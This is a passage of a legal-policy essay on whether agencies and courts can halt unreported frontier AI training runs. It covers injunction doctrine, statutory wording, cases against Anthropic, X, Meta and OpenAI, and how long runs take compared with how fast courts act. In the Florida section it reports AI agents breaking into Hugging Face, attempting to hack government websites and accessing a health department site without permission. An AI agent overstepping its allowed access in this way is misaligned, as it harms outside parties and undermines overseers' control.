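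An agency can still make a good argument that ignorance is itself the harm. Roberts accepted in *Winter* that part of the harm from a missing impact statement is that there may be "little if any information" about the dangers and how to reduce them. He thought it relevant that the Navy had used sonar in those waters for 40 years, and contrasted this with "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects". A frontier training run is more like the new activity, since its purpose is to produce abilities that earlier models lacked, and fining the developer would not reveal what those abilities are.

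Delay makes the harm worse. Ginsburg noted that the Navy's full study would be ready one month after the last exercise, too late to influence any of them. In *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), a case about a planned port in Maine, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, described the harm as a greater risk of bad decisions. As officials commit money and effort to a project, they become less willing to change course, even if a later study gives them good reason to. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model could become similarly reluctant, as could a regulator asked to make the developer start again.

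The agency can also argue that it is unfair to require proof of danger before a halt when the developer has hidden the evidence, because the developer would then gain by breaking the law. A judge can order the developer to hand over test results within a day or two, and assume they show danger if it refuses.

The developer's answer is that the remedy for a missing report is an order to produce it. An environmental impact statement can take years, so a project may be finished before anyone can read it. But a developer that has already planned its run and tested its checkpoints could write its report in days, and halting the run would add nothing to the report. If every missing report counted as irreparable harm, the second part of the test would be met automatically in every reporting case, which is the result the Supreme Court rejected in *Amoco*.

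The developer could also quote the end of *Winter*. The claim in that case was that the Navy had to prepare a study, "not that it must cease sonar training", so a judge could order the study and let the training continue. This argument would be weaker under a statute that forbids training without a report, because the agency would then be claiming that the developer must stop. *Winter* was also a case where a halt threatened national security.

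On balance, the agency is right about speed, because losing the chance to review a run while it is under way is a real harm that money cannot repair. That harm should be enough for an order to file within days. But the developer is right that a halt needs more. The harm justifies stopping the run only if the agency could act usefully on the report, such as by requiring safeguards or going to court over a danger, and would lose that chance if training continued during the review. A legislature can help by stating in the law what the review is for and how long it takes.

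### The 90-day run in court

In the example of the 90-day run, suppose the law forbids training until the developer has filed and lets the agency seek an injunction under the usual test. The employee who comes forward on day 30 brings records of how many chips the company is using and for how long, but knows of nothing worrying about the model.

The agency will probably win the case. The records show that the run has passed 10^26 operations, and the agency's files show that it received no report. The developer might dispute the operation count, but the run will soon be so far over the limit that the dispute will hardly matter.

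On irreparable harm, the agency has lost a third of the time in which it could have reviewed the run, and it loses more each day. An order to file by day 35 would prevent most of the remaining loss. The balance of hardships also favors an order to file over a halt. Filing would burden the developer very little, whereas a halt would leave an expensive cluster of chips idle. The agency can answer that the developer brought this on itself, and courts give less weight to self-inflicted harm, but they rarely ignore it. A compliance injunction also satisfies the public's interest in seeing the law obeyed. The judge would probably order the report and refuse the halt.

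Suppose the employee also brings the results of an internal test from day 28. The latest checkpoint gave testers detailed help with making a virus more contagious, well beyond what any earlier model could do. Emails show that the company has postponed securing the servers that hold the weights.

The agency's chance of winning the case barely changes, since the developer's duty to report does not depend on whether the model is dangerous. The other three parts of the test change much more. Deaths in an epidemic are clearly irreparable harm, and a few weeks of delay is minor by comparison. But the agency must still show that the order it wants would help prevent that harm. The day-28 checkpoint already exists, and stopping the training would not make it less capable or harder to steal. The agency would need to present evidence that more training would make the model more dangerous, or ask the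 judge to restrict the use and storage of the checkpoint as well.

Probability is the other difficulty. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), Judge Richard Posner proposed that a judge should grant a preliminary injunction if

P × H(plaintiff) > (1 − P) × H(defendant)

where P is the chance that the plaintiff will win the case, H(plaintiff) is the irreparable harm it would suffer without the order, and H(defendant) is the irreparable harm the order would do to the defendant. Suppose P is 90 per cent and a two-week halt would cost the developer $100 million. The right-hand side is then $10 million. If nothing suggests danger, the extra benefit of a halt over an order to file might be worth $1 million to the public, which makes the left-hand side $0.9 million, and the judge should refuse. If continued training carries a 2 per cent chance of doing $50 billion in damage,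 the expected harm is $1 billion. The left-hand side is then $900 million, and the judge should grant the halt.

All of these figures except P would be guesses in a real case. More importantly, a 2 per cent chance of disaster is not "likely" in the ordinary sense, so a judge could refuse the second halt under *Winter* however large the disaster might be. The agency's best response is to argue, as Breyer did, that the harm is the public having to bear a serious risk that nobody has reviewed, and that this harm is nearly certain. I expect a judge faced with the virus test would find a way to accept this argument, but the agency could not count on it.

 

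The public interest could also favour the developer. In *Winter*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave great weight to senior officers' statements about the training the Navy needed. A developer with military contracts might submit a similar statement that the armed forces need its next model soon, and a judge would hesitate to reject it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, who brings the case would also matter. Justice Department lawyers could make little use of the virus test, because section 8 leaves imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary's emergency orders. Section 8's limit covers officers and employees of the United States, so a state attorney general who had opted in could argue that it does not apply to a state's lawsuit. The developer might reply that a federal judge is also an officer of the United States.

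### Statutory wordings, from weakest to strongest

Because courts presume that the four-part test applies, the wording of an injunction clause largely determines what the government must prove.

| Wording | Example | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of injunctions | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | Whatever the general statute it borrows requires |
| The government may sue for an injunction | FRONTIER Act, section 4(j) | All four parts |
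| The court may grant what is "just and proper" | National Labor Relations Act, section 10(j) | All four parts, since *Starbucks* |
| An order "shall be granted" | Defense Production Act | A violation, but the judge can still refuse an injunction |
| The court weighs the equities and the likelihood of success | FTC Act, section 13(b) | Likely success and a public benefit, with no separate proof of irreparable harm |
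| The court "shall issue" an order without proof of irreparable harm | FRONTIER Act, section 8(m)(2) | An actual or impending violation of an emergency order |

The government is in the weakest position when a statute doesn't mention injunctions, because it must first find the power to get one elsewhere. State law can then make an injunction easier to get. In *People v. Greenberg* (2016), New York's highest court held that the attorney general need not show irreparable harm to get a permanent injunction under section 63(12) of the Executive Law, the statute that best fits an unregistered run. A developer could still argue that the usual test applies at the preliminary stage. In California, under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant if the government sues under a law that provides for injunctions and will probably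 win. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm.

A clause that only lets the government sue for an injunction establishes who may ask for one, but doesn't change the federal test for granting it. Some laws add that the judge may order compliance. The U.S. Code's *Injunctions*, which covers violations of certain financial regulations, allows an injunction "upon a proper showing" and separately lets a court command a person to comply. Such wording makes it easier to justify ordering a developer to file the missing report, but doesn't clearly help the government halt the training run.

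Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets a judge grant a preliminary injunction if, after weighing the equities and considering the FTC's likelihood of ultimate success, the judge finds that it would be in the public interest. Courts have long read this as sparing the FTC from proving irreparable harm. *Starbucks* does not rule out that reading, because Congress gave the FTC Act its own test, which it had not done for the labour board. A reporting law with similar wording would remove the agency's hardest task but still let the judge refuse a halt that would do more harm than good.

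Section 8(m)(2) of the FRONTIER Act is stronger still. In the U.S. House text, once the government shows that someone has violated an emergency order, or is about to, the court "shall issue" an order requiring compliance. The government need not show irreparable harm or that other remedies would be inadequate. This wording looks much more like the unequivocal statement missing in *Hecht*. The judge could choose the form of the order, but every permitted form must require compliance.

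However, section 8(m)(2) does not enforce the duty to report. It enforces an order that the commerce secretary has already issued after finding, at least provisionally, an imminent catastrophic risk. The provision may even hurt an agency seeking a halt under section 4, since a developer could point out that the drafters knew how to remove the irreparable-harm requirement and did so only for emergency orders. To remove it for unreported runs, Congress would have to add a clause to section 4 directing the court to suspend training, without proof of irreparable harm, until the developer has filed and any review period has ended. The extendable waiting period in merger law already works much like this.

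## What happened when courts were asked to stop AI training

Nobody appears to have asked a court to stop a training run because its developer failed to report it. The cases below concern song lyrics, personal data, child safety and catastrophic risk, and none enforces a duty to report, so they are only indirect evidence of how a judge would treat an unreported run. As of early December 2026, no judge in these cases was known to have ordered a developer to stop training a model. Regulators in Ireland and Brazil got companies to stop training on certain data, but both companies could keep training on other data.

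### Song lyrics and the word "cameo"

The clearest American ruling on restricting training is *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (2025). In October 2023, Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic in Tennessee for copyright infringement. They said it had copied the lyrics of at least 500 songs to train Claude, which could then reproduce them for users. A month later they asked for a preliminary injunction. The judge decided that he had no jurisdiction over Anthropic and sent the case to California, so the publishers had to ask again in August 2024.

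The publishers asked the court to make Anthropic keep up the filters that stop Claude from reproducing lyrics, and to bar it from training future models on their lyrics without permission. In a deal that Judge Eumi Lee approved in January 2025, Anthropic agreed to keep its existing filters, apply them to new models and look into any failures the publishers reported. It opposed the restriction on training, and Lee denied that request on March 25, 2025, 16 months after the publishers first made it. Anthropic released Claude 3, 3.5 and 3.7 during those 16 months.

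Lee objected partly to the scope of the request. The lawsuit listed 500 songs, but the order would have covered the publishers' catalogues, perhaps hundreds of thousands of songs, plus any they acquired later. She thought its limits were too poorly defined for an order that Anthropic could be held in contempt for violating.

Lee also found no irreparable harm. The publishers said that unlicensed training damaged their reputation and undercut the market for licences. Lee saw no evidence that training itself hurt anyone's reputation, and the filters already dealt with what Claude wrote for users. A court could award lost licence fees later, and the publishers were entitled to them only if training on lyrics without permission is illegal, which courts had not settled. Three months later, another judge in the same court, William Alsup, held in a case brought by authors that Anthropic's training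 on books it had bought was fair use, which copyright law permits.

An agency trying to stop an unreported run could avoid some of these problems. It can describe a run by its location, chips and operation count much more precisely than the publishers described their catalogues. If the law bans training without a report, the agency also has a settled right to enforce. But Lee's distinction between training and output would still be a problem. Most of the harm people fear from a frontier model would come from someone using or stealing it, or from the model acting on its own, and a developer would argue that safeguards against these make a halt unnecessary.

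Lee later granted an emergency order against OpenAI in a much narrower dispute. Cameo, which sells personalised videos, sued because OpenAI had given the same name to a feature of its video generator, Sora. On November 21, 2025, Lee barred OpenAI from using the name until December 22, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Temporarily Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ in Sora IP Lawsuit* (2025). In February 2026 she barred OpenAI from using it for the rest of the lawsuit, finding that Cameo would probably prove infringement, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026).

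OpenAI could obey the order Cameo won by renaming a feature. Cameo also benefited from a 2020 amendment to trademark law, in which Congress told judges to presume irreparable harm once a trademark owner shows that it will probably win. The defendant can try to rebut the presumption. Copyright law and the AI reporting laws have no such clause. A legislature could copy the trademark clause to make halts easier to get without forcing judges to grant them.

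### Personal data in Ireland, Germany and Brazil

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest, for using personal data. Ireland's Data Protection Commission enforces the GDPR against many large American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In May 2024, X, formerly Twitter, began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. X offered a way to opt out, but some users did not get it until July.

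In early August, the commission went to the High Court in Dublin, relying on a section of Ireland's Data Protection Act that had never been used before. The section lets the commission ask for an order suspending, restricting or banning the use of data when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. X called the requested order unwarranted and overbroad, but on August 8 it agreed to stop using posts it had collected from European users between May 7 and August 1. It made the promise permanent on September 4, and the judge then struck out the case without deciding whether X had broken the law.

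The commission quickly got a promise from X, but it covered only some of the data that went into Grok. xAI could keep training on everything else, and it released Grok-2 on August 13. The privacy group noyb complained to regulators in nine countries, asking among other things what had happened to the European posts that X had already fed into its systems. In April 2025 the Irish commission opened a formal inquiry into the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok.

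Meta had a similar plan for public posts on Facebook and Instagram. In June 2024, it postponed the plan at the Irish commission's request, without any lawsuit. It returned with a revised version in April 2025, and the commission did not try to stop it. A German consumer group, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, then asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order before training began on May 27. The court held a hearing on May 22 and refused the order the next day.

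The Cologne judges found on a preliminary review that Meta's plan was legal. They accepted that training AI was a legitimate interest and that Meta had no equally effective method that intruded less on privacy. In weighing that interest against users' rights, they relied on Meta's plans to use only public posts, leave out identifiers such as email addresses, and let users object or make their posts private. They also noted that the Irish commission had reached a similar view. They rejected the consumer group's argument that Meta would be combining data from two services in breach of another EU law, the Digital Markets Act.

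A Dutch foundation tried again in Schleswig-Holstein that summer, after training had started. The court refused in August because the foundation had waited too long to claim urgency. So the Irish commission's request in 2024 delayed Meta by about 11 months, and the two German lawsuits did not delay it.

On July 2, 2024, Brazil's data protection authority suspended, without needing a court order, the part of Meta's new privacy policy that let the company train AI on Brazilians' personal data. The policy had taken effect six days earlier. The authority doubted that Meta had a valid legal basis, and said that the company had not explained the change clearly, had made it too hard to object and had not protected children's data. It set a fine of 50,000 reais, then about $9,000, for each day Meta disobeyed. The federal suspension of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models,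 Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) mentions, also came from the government rather than a judge.

The authority refused Meta's request to reconsider, and in mid-July Meta switched off its generative AI features in Brazil. The authority lifted the suspension on August 30, after Meta agreed to notify users, make it easier to opt out and exclude data from under-18s' accounts for the time being. Meta then went ahead with the training. The daily fine was tiny for a company of its size, so it probably mattered less than the risk of a long dispute with a regulator in one of Meta's largest markets. As in X's case, the suspension did not interrupt the company's wider AI work, and Meta released its Llama 3.1 models in July while the suspension was in force.

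### What the successful requests had in common

| Request | What it covered | Burden of complying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Claude from reproducing lyrics | Filters that already existed | Small | Anthropic agreed |
| Keep lyrics out of Claude's training | Growing catalogues of songs | Large and hard to estimate | Judge refused |
| Stop calling a Sora feature "cameo" | One word and similar names | Small | Judge ordered it |
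| Stop training Grok on certain posts | European users' posts from a 12-week period | Moderate | X agreed |
| Stop training on Brazilians' data | Personal data of people in one country | Moderate | Agency ordered it, then lifted it after Meta made changes |
| Stop training on German users' posts | Public posts by adults on two services | Moderate | Judges refused |

The requests that changed what a company did were all fairly clear about what it had to stop doing, and the company could stop without giving up its next model. The consumer group in Cologne also made a clear request, but it lost because the judges thought Meta was obeying the law.

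Who asked for the halt also mattered. The Irish commission and the Brazilian authority had statutory power to seek or impose a suspension, and they would still be supervising the company after the case ended. This gave X and Meta a reason to settle with them that didn't apply to a consumer group. The comparison is imperfect because the German court was considering a later version of Meta's plan, with more safeguards than the version the Irish commission had objected to.

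Companies also made substantial concessions while requests for court orders were pending. Anthropic kept its filters, and X gave up the posts. An agency that can credibly seek an injunction may therefore get much of what it wants without one. But these companies gave up things they could do without. A halt order on a frontier run would stop the developer's main project, so the developer would have strong reason to fight it.

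A developer would have less reason to contest a halt that ended once it filed the missing report. In Brazil, Meta could similarly end the suspension by explaining its plans and changing some of them, although there the authority decided when Meta had done enough.

### Florida's request to stop new OpenAI models

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked for something much closer to a halt. On June 1, 2026, he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court in Highlands County. His office's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of deceiving the public about ChatGPT's safety, collecting data from young children and creating a public nuisance. It relies on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and on common law, the rules judges have developed through past cases. Uthmeier asked for penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages and an injunction, according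 to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The injunction he first sought would have blocked OpenAI from collecting certain data on children under 13 without a parent's consent, among other changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

The two sides then spent the summer arguing about which court should hear the case. A defendant can move a lawsuit from state to federal court, a step called removal, if the claim depends on federal law. OpenAI did this on the ground that Florida had cited the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. On July 10, Florida asked Judge Aileen Cannon to send the case back, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The state had cited the act only to give an example of conduct that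 Florida law also forbids, and had expressly given up any federal claim.

Florida's lawyers called OpenAI's position frivolous and an attempt to delay the case (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026). Cannon agreed with them about jurisdiction, and by September 10 she had returned the case to Highlands County (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). By then the lawsuit was more than three months old, and no court had considered whether ChatGPT was dangerous.

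On September 28, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, Florida's term for a preliminary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails. In the same motion, he asked the court to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop OpenAI from misrepresenting the product's safety, and order changes to how the chatbot talks, including its use of the first person and its tendency to prolong conversations.

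Most of Uthmeier's evidence for the halt was new. OpenAI's agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, had broken into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hack US government websites. One agent had accessed an Australian health department site without permission. Uthmeier also cited an Axios story, published two days earlier, about tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic. Walker and Lotz (2026) point out in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that most of the incidents investigated so far had caused no known harm outside the companies.

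OpenAI had also just announced that it was pausing training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Florida's lawyers emphasized this and Altman's public support for slowing down. They said of OpenAI, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," comparing the company to Odysseus, who had his crew bind him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

This argument is clever but not very strong. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that safety starts with what companies do themselves, and that OpenAI wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". Someone can sincerely want every developer to slow down and still object to a court order that stops only their own firm. The pause also weakens Florida's claim of urgency, because an order to stop has less immediate effect if OpenAI has already stopped training its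 most capable models. Florida can answer that OpenAI could resume at any time, and under *W. T. Grant* a judge may forbid conduct that a defendant has stopped but might well repeat.

Florida may find it easier to establish irreparable harm than the music publishers did, because courts in the state have often presumed it when a government sues to enforce its own laws. The incidents also happened while OpenAI was testing and using its agents, so Florida can connect them to development more directly than the publishers could connect Claude's answers to its training.

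The legal basis for a halt is weaker. Florida's trade practices law forbids deceptive and unfair conduct in commerce. If OpenAI deceives parents about ChatGPT or illegally collects children's data, a court would naturally order it to stop doing so. Neither violation makes it illegal to train the next model. To halt training, Florida would have to rely on its broader claims, such as that careless development is itself unfair or creates a public nuisance, and few courts have considered those theories for an unreleased product.

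The judge would also have to decide what counts as an independent guardrail, who is independent enough to approve one, and when OpenAI has done enough to resume training. Florida law requires an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. A reporting law would give the judge a much simpler test, which is whether the developer has filed the report.

Geography is another difficulty. All the OpenAI companies that Florida sued have their main offices in San Francisco, and in its original complaint, the state asked the court to stop harmful practices "in the State of Florida". A Florida judge can regulate what OpenAI offers to people there, but stopping the company from building a model in another state would reach much further, and OpenAI would probably challenge it as an attempt to regulate other states' commerce. Developers can also sue first. In April, xAI asked a federal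 court to block Colorado's attorney general from enforcing a state law in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

No ruling on Florida's motion was public by early December. A judge could easily grant the parts about children's data and safety claims while denying the part about new models. That would leave OpenAI free to train, much as the agreement on filters left Anthropic free to train in the lyrics case.

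### A private suit to freeze the frontier

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop SpaceX's AI business, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from developing or deploying new AI models. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, represents the plaintiffs, which are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. The groups cited cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' statements that their technology might one day destroy humanity (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

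Nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta under California's Unfair Competition Law, the same statute that could be used to enforce SB 53. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they list five practices as unlawful, including developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves recursively. As of November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

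The title of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* suggests that lawyers were already doubtful about suits like this. The nonprofits must first show standing, a personal stake that entitles them to sue. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have already lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging, so a future catastrophe doesn't qualify.

The groups have a way around this. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the state's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because its staff had spent time responding to an insurer policy that threatened the association's existing mission. Time spent preparing the lawsuit did not count. A nonprofit that had already diverted staff from other work to deal with the dangers of frontier AI might qualify the same way. The statute lets the California attorney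 general sue without having lost anything.

A federal court has rejected fear of a technological catastrophe as a basis for standing. In 2008, two men sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, because they thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them in 2010, holding that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. The nonprofits have much better evidence, because the people running the AI companies have warned about their own products, whereas physicists overwhelmingly thought the collider was safe. California's courts also have their own rules on standing. But warnings that AI could someday cause a catastrophe don't prove that the next model is likely to cause one.

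If the groups have standing, they must still show that the companies are breaking the law. A claim that a practice is unlawful must rest on a violation of another law, and no California statute forbids developing superintelligence. The Unfair Competition Law also covers "unfair" practices, which need not violate another statute. Judges have applied several tests for unfairness, including one that weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. Applying that test to frontier AI would mean weighing medical research, software and national defence against a risk of disaster that experts disagree about.

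The order would also be hard to write. Swenson describes a ban on new models, while Ngugi (2026), in *Four Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, and SpaceXAI*, describes a freeze on AI capabilities at current levels. A ban on new models would stop a company from training even a small model that is weaker than the ones it already sells. A freeze on capabilities would allow that model but could forbid further reinforcement learning on an existing one, and the judge would need an agreed way to measure whether the training had made the model more capable.

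California judges can also decline to hear an unfair-competition claim that would require them to regulate an industry. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), an appeals court refused to decide how health insurers should share financial risk with doctors' groups, because that was a question of economic policy for the legislature. AI companies will surely make the same argument against a freeze on their most important products. An agency enforcing a ban on unreported training would have a good answer, because the legislature would already have decided which runs may not go ahead and what the developer must do to continue.

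## Court time against training time

Florida and OpenAI spent more than three months arguing over which court should hear the state's case. xAI trained Grok 3, one of the largest models of early 2025, in about 90 days. At that pace, a developer could finish a model before a judge had looked at any evidence about it. The value of a power to halt training therefore depends on how long runs last and how quickly an agency can get an order.

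### How long a run lasts

Developers rarely disclose how long their training runs last. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, lists durations for some of the largest models: 95 days for OpenAI's GPT-4, 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 90 for Grok 3. Grok 3 is the most recent frontier-scale model on the list and the only one above 10^26 operations, at 3.5 × 10^26. The invented run is similar, with 3 × 10^26 operations over 90 days.

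Newer runs may be longer. In an analysis of 38 leading language models, Epoch AI found that training time had grown by about 40 per cent a year since 2020. Starting from Grok 3's 90 days, that trend would give about 165 days by now, but the projection is shaky because the very largest models show no such growth between GPT-4 in 2023 and Grok 3 in 2025. Epoch also estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because chips and training methods improve so quickly that a developer would do better to start later with better ones.

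Some runs are much shorter. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model that the company pretrained on about 8,000 chips. Faults and other overhead took up 51 hours, a tenth of the total, which implies that the main pretraining phase lasted about 21 days. By the usual rule of thumb, that phase used about 6 × 10^24 operations, far below a 10^26 reporting threshold. But a developer with many more chips could fit a frontier run into a similar period, and an agency that learned of it on day 30 would be too late to halt it.

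### Where a run begins and ends

Most of these figures measure pretraining, and developers often say training has finished when only pretraining has. In a post headed *Grok foundation model V9-Medium (1.5T) has finished training*, Elon Musk wrote that fine-tuning was under way and reinforcement learning would begin in a few days.

The Allen Institute for AI has published an unusually full timetable for Olmo 3, an open model far below frontier scale. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining and related stages took about 47 days, followed by nine days of post-training. After releasing the model, they continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days to produce Olmo 3.1. The run took 47, 56 or 77 days, depending on whether post-training and the later extension are counted. A halt order on day 50 would prevent none of a 47-day run, 11 per cent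 of a 56-day run and 35 per cent of a 77-day run.

Microsoft built its model by training three specialist models with reinforcement learning, one for science and mathematics, one for coding, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then combining them. A law that requires a report for each run would have to specify whether such training counts as one run or several.

In continual reinforcement learning, a model keeps learning while people use it, so a training run would have no end. Developers usually stop training a system before they deploy it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that systems trained by reinforcement learning should keep adapting, because conditions keep changing after deployment. If frontier developers did this, an agency would always have some training left to stop, but might struggle to show when an unreported run had begun. California's cumulative count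 shows when a model first passes 10^26 operations, but it doesn't help with a model that passed that mark a year ago and has been learning ever since.

### The agency's clock

In the invented case, an employee contacts the agency on day 30. Staff first confirm that the developer has not filed, then interview the employee and compare the chip records with other evidence, such as electricity use or cloud company bills. They could also demand documents from the developer, but that might take weeks and would reveal the investigation.

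A federal agency then usually refers the case to the Justice Department, whose lawyers must be convinced that the evidence will hold up. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the FTC can send their own lawyers to court instead. The National Labor Relations Board can too, but its members must first authorise the request. A well-prepared agency and department might finish all this in eight days, file the complaint and the request for a TRO on day 38, and get the order on day 40. In the earlier version of the example, training stopped on day 32, which left only two days for all these steps.

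Rushing to court increases the risk of factual mistakes. In July 2023 the SEC persuaded a federal judge in Utah to freeze the assets of a cryptocurrency company, Debt Box, without hearing from the company. An SEC lawyer had wrongly told him that Debt Box had closed bank accounts in the previous 48 hours and was moving money abroad. The judge lifted the order that October, later sanctioned the SEC, and made it pay about $1.8 million in costs. An agency that misread chip records could lose its case the same way and have less credibility in the next one.

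Rule 65(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge grant a temporary restraining order (TRO) without notice to the other side. The agency must provide sworn facts showing that immediate and irreparable harm will occur before the developer can respond. Its lawyer must also explain in writing what they did to notify the developer, or why they should not have to. The order lasts up to 14 days, which the judge can extend to 28, or longer if the developer agrees. The judge must hold the preliminary injunction hearing as soon as possible, ahead of almost all other business. The developer can ask the judge to lift the order after giving the agency two days' notice.

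A large AI company can have lawyers in court within hours, so many judges would want to hear from it before stopping an expensive run. This need not delay the order by more than a day or two.

The next stage takes much longer, as cases brought by other agencies show.

| Case | Emergency order | Time from filing to ruling on a preliminary injunction |
|---|---|---|
| SEC v. Telegram (2019–20), over a new digital currency | Same day | 165 days |
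| FTC v. Microsoft (2023), over the Activision purchase | Next day | About four weeks |
| FTC v. Tapestry (2024), over the Capri purchase | Companies agreed to wait | 184 days |
| FTC v. Kroger (2024), over the Albertsons purchase | Companies agreed to wait | 288 days |
| The labour board's case against Starbucks (2022) | None | 100 days |

The longest cases are a poor guide to how fast a court can move. Kroger and Tapestry had agreed not to complete their deals before the ruling, and Telegram had agreed to postpone its currency, so the agencies didn't need a quick decision. Microsoft's merger agreement had a mid-July deadline, and the judge held a five-day hearing and ruled before then. The Starbucks case is more worrying for an AI agency because the workers had lost their jobs three months before the board went to court, and nothing protected them during the 100 days that followed.

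Judges have also moved quickly in recent AI cases. On February 27, 2026, a presidential directive told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the company sued the Department of War and other agencies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* on March 26, 27 days after the directive. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* barred the defendants from carrying out the directive. In *X.AI v. Ellison*, a challenge to a Minnesota law, the judge ruled on a preliminary injunction 37 days after it was requested.

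At the pace of the Minnesota case, an agency that wins a temporary restraining order (TRO) could still see it expire before the court rules on a preliminary injunction. Suppose the agency files on day 38 of the run and gets the TRO on day 40. With one 14-day extension, the TRO expires on day 68, but the ruling comes on day 75. The developer can train for those seven days unless it agrees to stay paused. A judge could keep the TRO in force past day 68, but under *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), an appeals court may treat an overlong TRO as a preliminary injunction, which the developer can appeal.

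Appeals add more uncertainty. A developer that loses can ask the trial judge, and then the appeals court, to suspend the injunction while it appeals. An agency that loses can ask the appeals court for an emergency injunction. In the Microsoft case, the Ninth Circuit refused the FTC's request within days of the trial judge's ruling, and Microsoft bought Activision that October. The Ninth Circuit didn't decide the appeal until May 2025, almost two years after that ruling. For a training run, the rulings on these emergency requests would matter far more than the appeal.

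### How much of the run is left

If a developer trains at a steady pace, the share of the run that an order can still prevent is

max(0, 1 − (d + l)/T)

where d is the day the agency discovers the run, l is the number of days it then needs to get an order, and T is the length of the run in days. The maximum simply stops the result from going below zero when the order comes after the end of the run. With d = 30 and T = 90, a TRO after 10 days leaves 1 − 40/90, or about 56 per cent. A preliminary injunction after 60 days leaves nothing.

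The table gives the result for other days of discovery. The middle column assumes eight days of preparation, no TRO, and a preliminary injunction 37 days after filing, as in the Minnesota case.

| Day of discovery | Order after 10 days | Order after 45 days | Order after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 50% | 33% |
| 15 | 72% | 33% | 17% |
| 30 | 56% | 17% | 0% |
| 60 | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| 80 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

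Each day of delay, whether before discovery or in court, gives the run another day of training, so an agency gains most by shortening the longer delay. If it discovers a 90-day run on day 30 and needs 60 days to get an order, the legal delay is the main problem. Cutting that delay to 10 days would prevent 56 per cent of the run, while discovering the run on its first day would prevent only 33 per cent. Once the agency can get a temporary restraining order in 10 days, faster courts could prevent at most another 11 per cent of the run, but earlier discovery could prevent another 33 per cent. If the agency discovers the run on day 80 or later, even an order that takes 10 days would not arrive before the run ends.

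The length of the run matters just as much. If a run is discovered on day 30 and a court orders a halt 10 days later, an agency could prevent 76 per cent of a 165-day run, but only 11 per cent of a 45-day one. A developer could shorten its run by using more chips, although few companies have thousands of spare chips.

The formula overstates what a TRO achieves, because the order mostly delays the remaining training. It also doesn't account for the wording of the law. The hypothetical run reaches 10^26 operations on day 30. If the duty to report began only then, an agency that heard about the run on day 5 would have to wait 25 days before it could show a violation, which would rule out the first two rows of the table.

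### When the agency waits

Delay also weakens an agency's legal case, because a judge may doubt that the harm is urgent. A recent example comes from Minnesota, although in that case a developer was trying to stop a state. On May 7, 2026, Minnesota enacted a ban, due to take effect on August 1, on AI tools that make realistic nude images of identifiable people from ordinary photos. xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool edits images, sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on July 27 and asked for a temporary restraining order two days later.

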